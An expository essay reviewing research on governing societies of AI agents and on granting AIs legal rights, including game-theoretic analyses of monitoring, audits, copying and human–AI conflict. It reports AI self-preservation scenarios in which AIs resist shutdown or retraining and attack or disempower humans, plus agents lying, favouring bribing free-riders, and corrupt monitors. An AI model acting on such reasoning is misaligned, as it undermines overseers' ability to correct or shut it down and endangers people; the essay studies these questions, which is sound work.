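In *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, Zhengye Han (2026) compared two ways to improve a badly performing group of agents, changing its rules and using a more capable model. In one task, a group had to find the right answer among twelve using clues on 16 cards, and no agent saw all of them. An 8-billion-parameter version of Llama answered correctly every time under a rule that dealt out every card once and collected the checked clues in a shared table. Its accuracy was 58 percentage points higher than that of a 70-billion-parameter version with no such rule. When the rule dealt only two cards to each of three agents, accuracy was 26%. The larger model could reason better about the clues it received, but it couldn't guess the ones it never saw.

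Stronger models can make a rule redundant. In three other tasks, Han compared working rules with deliberately broken ones. DeepSeek V3.2 did much better with the working rules, and Gemini 2.5 Pro benefited less. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did equally well with either set because it could work out the same information from the raw records.

Han also simulated agents that might lie for private gain. Checking 10% of their reports raised the group's accuracy from 26.5% to 53.5%, a larger gain than came from making the agents somewhat better informed. If a check could never reveal a lie (q = 0), sanctions of any size had no effect, because the expected fine was zero. When Han replaced the simulated agents with language models, the models told the truth in all 2,400 decisions, so there was no lying for the audits to deter.

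### Proposals for a whole society

These experiments involve a few agents and one or two rules. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* argues that safety should be treated as a property of both the individual models and the institutions they operate under. Several authors have sketched what such institutions might be.

The most elaborate sketch is in Ruan (2026), in *Governance by Design*. It follows the sociologist Talcott Parsons, who held that every lasting society must secure resources (adaptation), pursue common goals (goal attainment), hold its members together (integration) and preserve its values (latency). Each function has an institution, and each institution has to perform all four functions internally, which gives sixteen cells:

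| | Adaptation | Goal attainment | Integration | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Investment | Production | Entrepreneurship | Economic commitments |
| Politics | Administration and resources | Executive | Legislature and parties | Authority and legitimation |
| Community | Allocation and interests | Citizenship and enforcement | Courts and interpretation | Normative base |
| Values | Education and culture | Kinship and socialisation | Moral community | Ultimate culture |

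Control starts with human values, which constrain the community. The community constrains politics, and politics constrains the economy. Ruan again split each cell into four and looked for the resulting 64 functions among the agents built on OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent system. At most 19% of the functions were present, and nothing coordinated them.

That figure means little unless Parsons was right that a society needs all of these parts. Ruan also examined five existing governance frameworks, including the EU's AI Act, and found that none of them covers investment or kinship. The frameworks may have missed something important, or AI agents may not need an institution for kinship. Ruan accepts a different objection, that Parsons assumed societies tend towards integration, whereas some agents will try to get round any rule. Ruan replies that the sixteen cells specify what to build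 and don't predict that agents will comply.

Törnberg offers seven principles instead of a full design. Three of them are that those who benefit from an institution should also contribute to it, that anyone should be able to challenge its decisions, and that its designers should keep testing and revising the rules. Törnberg also runs MoltJournal, a scientific journal for AI agents that applies some of the principles. Operators earn the right to submit papers by having their agents review other papers adequately.

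In *Governing AI Agents with Democratic 'Algorithmic Institutions'*, Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026) object to the usual remedy of building more automated systems to control existing ones, because each added layer leaves people less room to act. They want people to set and record every agent's objectives, and they want many local public bodies to experiment with rules and audit the results.

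*A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance* (Zhang, Yue and Fang, 2022) treats regulation as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. Either the regulator or the AI firm can lead, and the paper suggests one arrangement for civil uses of AI and the other for military and safety-critical uses.

A small example, not taken from that work, shows why leading matters. Suppose a firm gains 1 by breaking a rule and pays 4 if an inspector catches it. An inspection costs the regulator 0.5, and catching a violation is worth 2 to it. If neither side can commit, both randomise, because the firm would break the rule if it were never inspected, and inspections would be wasted if the firm always complied. In equilibrium, the regulator inspects a quarter of the time and the firm breaks the rule a quarter of the time. If the regulator can commit to inspecting slightly more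 often than that, the firm always complies. That commitment is hard to keep once inspections stop finding violations. If the firm leads instead, it can put its product on the market first and leave the regulator to deal with the consequences.

The proposals divide power as follows:

| | Who writes the rules | Who monitors | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdullah X | The designer of the workflow | A program that checks permissions | Whoever can approve an exception |
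| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | The designers, in a public file | A program with fixed thresholds | The designers, by changing the file |
| Ruan | A legislature, within limits set by human values | An enforcement body | Courts and constitutional limits, with human values above them |
| Törnberg | People set the goals and acceptable risks | Reviewers and editors judged on their record | Independent appeals and an accountable human authority |
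| Almeida and colleagues | People, through many public bodies | Human auditors, with automated help | The same public bodies |
| Zhang and colleagues | The regulator, if it leads | The follower observes the leader's move | Nobody, since the follower can only respond |

### Are good incentives enough?

Pierucci and colleagues want to rely on incentives because nobody can reliably check what an agent prefers. This is a strong argument for sanctions wherever a monitor can see what agents do. But fines can't deter violations that nobody can detect, and fining people or agents by mistake also does harm. Baltaji and Varshney cite Huang and colleagues, who showed that contracts between agents always lose some welfare and argue that agents also need to be prosocial.

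Prosocial agents need less monitoring. Suppose defecting in the prisoner's dilemma gains an agent 1, but the agent cares enough about its partner that defecting also feels like a loss of 0.6. Its net gain is 0.4, so the expected fine has to exceed 0.4 to deter it. With a fine of 4, the monitor needs to catch more than 10% of defections, compared with more than 25% if the agent didn't care about its partner.

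Telling agents to be prosocial doesn't reliably make them so. Luna leaders whose instructions put the group first still went easy on free-riders who paid them. Training may work better, but tests can't confirm that it has worked if the agent recognises them as tests. It makes sense to use sanctions where conduct is easy to check and to look for prosocial agents where it isn't. Enforcers should therefore be prosocial, since much of their job is judgement, which is hard to check.

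### Votes and copies

Many human institutions give each member one vote. This rule fails for agents because anyone can copy them. If 100 people have one agent each and one person copies hers 100 times, she controls 101 of the 200 votes.

One remedy is to give votes to principals, but this requires someone to verify who is behind each agent and leaves independent agents without a vote. Törnberg ties accountability to identifiable people or organisations, and MoltJournal ties it to persistent operators, who keep their record when they replace an agent.

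Using copies of the same judge is a problem even when nobody is cheating. If three independent judges are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time. Three copies that make the same mistakes are still right only 80% of the time, although their unanimous verdict looks more convincing. Törnberg therefore wants reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different families of models. In one of Han's tasks, several reports repeated the same misleading clue. Voting and debate preserved the error, while checking each report against the original record worked far better.

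Copying weakens fines as well. An agent that can abandon its identity and start again under a new one will never pay a fine larger than the cost of a new identity. If a new identity costs 0.5 and defecting gains the agent 1, no fine can deter it, even if the monitor catches every defection. The institution can solve this by requiring a deposit from every newcomer. If the deposit is 5 and an agent loses it when caught defecting, catching just over 20% of defections is enough to deter them. But a deposit also keeps out honest newcomers who can't afford it.

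### Who monitors the monitor?

The condition for deterring a defector also applies to a corrupt monitor. If a monitor can take a bribe of 1, its expected loss from taking it must be more than 1. If human auditors can check only 2% of its decisions, the penalty must be above 50. Such a penalty may be feasible for a company that sells monitoring services and has a large deposit at stake, but it makes less sense for the AI model itself, which may have nothing to lose.

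Having a second AI watch the first helps only if the two fail in different ways. Two copies of a model that excuses free-riders who pay would probably both excuse them. Elections are another option. Baltaji and Varshney cite a study by Faulkner and colleagues in which elected leaders improved the results of groups of language models. But Seyedin's single-model groups kept their managers through every election, so groups may not use their right to vote a monitor out.

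Publishing a monitor's decisions isn't enough either, as the bribery games showed. Someone must also be able to act on them. In the United Nations University article *The AI Rules Are Being Rewritten By The Players Themselves*, Tshilidzi Marwala (2026) argues that before an automated market goes live on a national scale, it should pass a stress test and have a named regulator with the power to withdraw it.

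### Should humans have the last word?

Törnberg, Ruan, and Almeida and colleagues all put human authority above the institution. Ostrom's distinction between three levels of rules can make this precise: operational rules govern everyday conduct, collective-choice rules govern how operational rules are changed, and constitutional rules determine who has the power to change them. Agents could run everyday operations and perhaps adjust some rules, while people kept control of the constitutional level.

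The practical objection is that people are too slow. Agents that exchange tens of thousands of messages can do a lot of damage before anyone reads those messages, so many designers want other AI systems to monitor the agents. Almeida and colleagues recognise this problem and accept automated help, but not a system in which only machines can check machines. Keeping people at the constitutional level partly answers the objection because they wouldn't have to approve each action, but they would still need to notice in time that something had gone wrong.

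Human authority can also become a formality when officials approve AI-designed rules without understanding them. Marwala points out that AI systems now search through millions of possible market rules and find designs that human analysts could not.

Giving humans the authority leaves open which humans should have it. A platform's owner, for example, may write rules that suit the platform. Törnberg argues that those in charge must be accountable to the people affected, and that experiments can measure whether agents pursue the goals they were given but not whether those goals are legitimate. Nobody has yet said who would hold such an authority to account in a society that crosses borders, or how people outside the country that set up the authority could remove it.

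## Legal standing for AI agents: would rights make conflict less likely?

Fines and deposits deter an agent only if it has something to lose. Under current law, an AI owns nothing, and its owner may delete it at any time. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that these conditions make catastrophic conflict between humans and capable AIs more likely. They propose giving such AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue. Their argument is based on human safety and doesn't depend on whether AIs are conscious.

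### A prisoner's dilemma with higher stakes

Salib and Goldstein consider AIs whose goals partly conflict with people's and that can anticipate what people will do. These AIs are moderately powerful, so people can't reliably control them, but the AIs would run a real risk in an open fight.

The owner of such an AI would prefer one that shared more of the owner's goals, and so has a reason to shut down or retrain the current one. The AI can foresee this and has a reason to resist. If it resisted, police and governments would probably side with the owner, so the AI also has a reason to disempower people in general.

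The model treats all humans as one player and all AIs as another. "Attack" covers anything that permanently stops the other side from pursuing its goals, so a human attack may be no more than a shutdown. The AIs' payoff comes first:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Attacking is better whatever the other side does, so both attack and get 1,000.

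Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the game could instead be a stag hunt or a game of chicken. The type of game depends largely on how much each side needs the other. If an AI still relies on people to run power stations and replace broken chips, it gains less by defeating them. If victory brings either side 2,500 instead of 5,000, for example, the game becomes a stag hunt. Each side then does better by leaving the other alone if the chance that the other will do the same is above two thirds.

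The dependence has to be mutual, though. If victory is worth 2,500 to humans but still 5,000 to AIs, the AIs attack regardless of what humans do, and humans, expecting this, attack too. If robots could maintain AIs' hardware, AIs would depend less on humans, and the dilemma might return however much people depended on AIs.

Treating humanity as one player also hides a conflict among humans. A company that shuts down a misaligned AI keeps the benefit, while everyone shares the risk of retaliation. The company might therefore shut the AI down even when people as a whole would be better off at peace.

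### Why a ban on deletion may not be enough

A more obvious reform would be to forbid people to delete AIs or change their goals. Owners could still make an AI work for them nearly all the time, which Salib and Goldstein call exploitation. With such a ban, the game becomes:

| | Humans exploit | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs obey | 1,500, 3,500 | 3,000, 3,000 |

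In the only equilibrium, humans exploit the AIs and the AIs don't attack, because they get 1,500 by holding back and only 1,000 by attacking. The ban therefore prevents war with these numbers, but it does so by moving 1,500 from humans to AIs, and small changes to the payoffs can make it fail. The AIs must get more than 1,000, or they will attack. Humans must keep more than 3,000, or they will prefer to leave the AIs alone, and the AIs will then attack. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer could meet both conditions.

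The AIs would also doubt that the ban would last. Humans would lose whatever the AIs gained from it, so humans would be tempted to repeal it as soon as the losses became large.

### Trade as a reason to keep the peace

A contract can leave both sides better off. Suppose an AI offers to design a vaccine in return for computing time. If nobody enforces the deal, each side gains by taking what the other provides and giving nothing back. Salib and Goldstein put the payoffs at 3 each if both sides keep the deal, 5 for the cheat and 0 for the other if one side cheats, and 1 each if both cheat. If a court makes a lone cheat pay damages, the payoffs of 5 and 0 become 2 each, and both sides then do best by keeping the deal.

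The AI needs property rights too, because otherwise its owner could take whatever it earned. It also needs to be able to sue for damage, or people could extort good terms by threatening to destroy it.

A contract never to attack would be worthless, since a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein rely instead on a long series of small contracts, each of which a court can enforce:

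| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs trade | 0, 5,000 | 3 each per exchange, for as long as trade lasts |

After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have had by attacking.

### How much future does peace need?

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma from the first section, cooperation can last if the chance of another round, r, is at least 1/3. At that value, cooperating throughout is worth exactly as much as defecting once and meeting defection ever after:

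3/(1 − r) = 4 + r/(1 − r).

The condition is much harder to meet when one attack wins a large prize and ends the game. Trade is then worth 3/(1 − r) on average, which exceeds 5,000 only if r is above 99.94%. Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting, the lower weight that players give to later or less certain gains, and suggest that including it would generally just mean more exchanges. But if r is 99.9%, future trade is worth 3,000 on average, and more exchanges cannot raise it to 5,000.

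Whether 99.94% is plausible depends on how long an exchange takes. Trade has to last an average of about four and a half years if an exchange takes a day, and more than sixteen centuries if it takes a year. In general, the value of a period's trade, as a share of what an attack would bring, must exceed the chance that trade ends in that period. For example, if there is a 5% chance each year that relations collapse, a year of trade has to be worth more than 5% of what an attack would bring.

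The model also makes peace look safer than it is, because it fixes the attacker's total at 5,000 however much the attacker has already earned from trade. A side that has earned 6,000 would therefore lose by attacking. This assumption makes sense if war would destroy everything that trade had produced. But the AI in Salib and Goldstein's example, which wants to discover prime numbers, would keep the primes it had already found. It would compare the gains from attacking only with the gains from future trade.

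In the three-round example in the paper's appendix, each round of trade earns each side 4, and an attacker ends with a total of 10 regardless of what it earned earlier. Both sides therefore trade to the end and get 12. If an attacker could keep the 8 it had earned in the first two rounds, attacking in the third would give it 18, so it would do better to attack than to trade.

Mutual attack also remains an equilibrium even when trade is worth more than conquest. Let V be the value of all future trade. Trading is the better choice only if the chance that the other side will trade is above

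1,000/(V − 4,000).

That is one in six if V is 10,000, one half if V is 6,000, and almost 100% if V is barely above 5,000. Salib and Goldstein think that granting rights early would help to build this trust. People who give rights to AIs still too weak to demand them give up gains they could have taken by force, which makes their peaceful intentions more believable.

They also cite evidence that trade calms conflicts among humans. In one randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. But AI agents, unlike either side in that conflict, could copy themselves and might soon be better than humans at every kind of work.

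### If AIs are better at everything

Resources alone can't sustain trade forever, because exchanges stop once each resource has reached whoever values it most. Lasting peace therefore requires human work to stay useful to AIs. Salib and Goldstein argue that comparative advantage could keep it useful even if AIs become better than people at every task.

In their example, Alice is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, would take an hour and charge $300. Alice is faster, but doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she hires Betty.

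An AI that is short of computer chips might hire people for the same reason. Every hour of computing it uses to steer a maintenance robot is an hour it can't use for its own goals. People don't need advanced chips to live, so the AI could offer them things it produces easily in return, such as vaccine formulas. This holds however capable the AI is, as long as it is short of something that people don't use up.

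The argument fails if the AI is short of energy, because people need energy too. Salib and Goldstein accept that such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. They hope a very capable AI would first end the shortage, perhaps by inventing fusion reactors.

More basically, comparative advantage explains why Alice does better by hiring Betty than by doing the work herself, but not why she doesn't just take Betty's savings. If Alice could rob Betty safely, the $200 she saves by hiring her would be a weak reason not to. Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee that Betty will earn enough to live on. An AI's gains from trade have to be compared with what it could gain by seizing land, energy and chips, which become more valuable to it as it learns to use them better.

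### When one side is much stronger

Salib and Goldstein's other reason for optimism is that war is wasteful. If a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning, each expects 40% from fighting. Both therefore prefer any peaceful split that gives each of them more than 40%.

Suppose that the AI's chance of winning rises to 90%. It then expects 72% from a war, and humans expect 8%. The range of possible deals is as wide as before, but any deal would leave humans with between 8% and 28%. Peace with a stronger party may therefore be possible only on terms that most people would consider a disaster.

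People might also see this coming and prefer to fight now for an expected 40% rather than wait for at most 28%. Political scientists call this the Thucydides Trap, after the historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of a rising Athens. Salib and Goldstein reply that trade makes the total grow. With these numbers, the total would have to grow by at least 43% to make waiting worthwhile, or to five times its size if humans ended up with only 8%.

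Property rights could speed up the shift in power, since an AI with money can buy chips, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein answer that rights matter only for moderately powerful AIs. A much stronger AI could defeat humanity with or without rights, and a weak one would stay under control even if it had money.

The claim about weak AIs is nearly true by definition. If money would make a weak AI dangerous, they reclassify it as moderately powerful, because it could probably have obtained resources anyway by persuading people to help. But an AI that has to trick people out of money is easier to stop than one with a legal right to earn it.

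Salib and Goldstein accept that giving rights to moderately powerful AIs might only postpone a war until humans can no longer win it. If there would be a war now without rights, and humans would certainly lose a later one, then rights improve humanity's chances only if they are more likely to bring lasting peace than humans are to win a war now.

They would therefore attach duties to the rights. These duties would forbid AIs to improve their own abilities without human oversight or to invest in weapons and political influence, and might require them to disclose how they use their computing power. Penalties would have to be severe, because a violation may do no visible harm until it is too late. People could also prepare a way to cripple the production of advanced chips after an AI takeover. Even an unreliable system would lower the value of attacking, but an accident with it could do great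 damage.

### Can either side keep the bargain?

The promise of future trade can restrain an AI only if its goals stay the same over time. In the tests described earlier, language models' rankings of outcomes were often inconsistent and had little effect on how hard the models worked. An AI like that has little reason to attack anyone to achieve its goals, but the promise of future computing time would also give it little reason to behave well. Developers also retrain their models, and a new version may not share the goals the old one was saving for.

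AIs would have to trust human courts and legislatures. Salib and Goldstein point out that foreign companies and immigrants usually keep their property even though many can't vote, because governments that taxed them too heavily would lose the benefits of trade.

An example in one of their footnotes suggests the opposite. The Portuguese Inquisition took the assets of rich merchants of Jewish descent, which damaged the whole country's trade, but the king and the nobility could do little about it. Gains from trade protect an owner only if the people who could seize the property would also bear the loss. A company that wants its servers back might ignore the trade that other people would lose.

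Salib and Goldstein think the law coordinates people and can't produce just any outcome. A judge is unlikely to ignore a statute and enforce an AI's contract on game-theoretic grounds, so somebody has to change the statute first.

### Rights, off-switches and welfare

Several people, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the historian Yuval Harari, worry that rights would make it harder to switch off a dangerous AI. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, reply that this depends on the kind of legal person an AI becomes. The state creates corporations and can dissolve them, but it only recognises the status of humans, who are natural persons, and can't take that status away. Salib and Goldstein want AIs to have rights like those of corporations, which Alexander and Simon think would leave the state free to end an AI's legal existence.

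Alexander and Simon argue that US law would allow a compulsory off-switch even for an AI with the legal status of a natural person, provided that the switch only suspended the AI and saved its weights (the numbers set during training) and its current state. They compare this to quarantine and pre-trial detention, which restrict people's freedom without ending their lives. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify.

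However, a legal distinction between suspension and deletion may not reassure the AI. In Salib and Goldstein's model, any shutdown that stops the AI from reaching its goal counts as an attack. Suspension is less threatening than deletion only if the AI expects to be restarted, and even a temporary suspension may make it miss a goal that has a deadline.

*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further, proposing that AIs own their weights and the computing resources they need to exist, and that nobody could take these away. This might reassure AIs more, but it would prevent judges from barring AIs that break the law from computing power, which AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) suggests as a deterrent.

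The moral case for AI rights is separate from the strategic one and starts from the possibility that AIs can suffer. If they can, a harmless AI deserves protection as much as a dangerous one. The strategic argument, which would support rights for a powerful AI even if it felt nothing, offers little to an AI that suffers but will never threaten anyone.

Salib and Goldstein think that contract and property rights would also be good for any AI that has welfare, because it could choose its own work and goals. But they add that if AIs are given rights for the sake of safety, overriding those rights in an emergency has lower moral stakes than overriding human rights. That holds only if the AI can't be wronged, and they meant their argument to avoid the question of whether it can.

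### Liability, duties and insurance

The simplest alternative is to make people pay for the harm their AIs do. A developer, owner or user who has to pay has a reason to prevent the harm, and the AI needs no legal standing. But when a highly autonomous agent harms someone, it may be hard to show that any particular person or company was at fault, as AI Frontiers points out.

Strict liability, which doesn't require fault, avoids this problem. It also gives owners more reason to shut down an AI at the first sign of trouble. The law should encourage that when people can control the AI. But an AI that can fight back would then have more reason to fear shutdown, and that fear drives the conflict in Salib and Goldstein's model.

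Lawmakers could also impose duties on AIs without giving them rights. Salib and Goldstein argue that the threat of punishment would then be useless, because an AI that owns nothing and expects deletion can't be made worse off. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose training AIs to obey the law for its own sake, so that obedience doesn't depend on penalties. This is attractive if the training works, but Salib and Goldstein are writing about AIs whose training has at least partly failed.

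Giving an AI legal standing could weaken liability. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of damage, so the expected harm is $10,000. If the agent alone is liable and owns $1,000, its expected loss is only $10. The victims would bear nearly all of the harm, and the company behind the agent might pay nothing.

Compulsory insurance would close most of this gap. An insurer would charge at least $10,000 for full cover, but less if the agent were safer, so whoever paid the premium would have a reason to make it safer. Victims could use a public register to find out whom to claim from. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider both measures for advanced robots, together with a status of "electronic person" for the most autonomous. Insurance and registration don't require that status, because an owner can hold the policy and register the agent. Insurance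 would not help against an AI takeover, though, because nobody would be left to pay the claims.

### The law in late 2026

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on the businesses and other bodies that provide, import, distribute or use AI systems. It gives the systems no rights or duties.

AIs have no rights or duties of their own under US law either, and four states have passed laws to keep it that way. Idaho passed the first in 2022. Under its legislature's *Prohibition of AI Personhood* (2022), artificial intelligence "shall not be granted personhood in the state of Idaho". According to *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026), the bill's sponsor warned of orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024, and AI Frontiers counted Tennessee as the fourth by September 2026.

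The Utah Legislature's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for an AI. *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* defines legal personhood to cover the rights and obligations of both individuals and persons "other than an individual", so the ban seems to exclude the corporate-style rights that Salib and Goldstein want as well as human ones.

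Since 2022, legislators have introduced such bills in twelve states. Oklahoma's House passed one 94 to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, which had not become law by September, would also declare AI systems nonsentient.

The laws change little for now, because AIs already had no rights. Their main effect is to stop judges from recognising AI personhood later. Some supporters want to prevent companies from blaming their products for harm, but *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* points out that a ban on AI liability doesn't make corporate responsibility clearer.

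The bans may also be easier to get round than they look. AI Frontiers notes that they don't address whether an AI can run a corporation. A corporation can already own property, make contracts and sue, so an AI running one might gain most of the rights Salib and Goldstein propose without becoming a legal person. The state could still dissolve the corporation, and an AI that knew this would have less reason to count on future trade.
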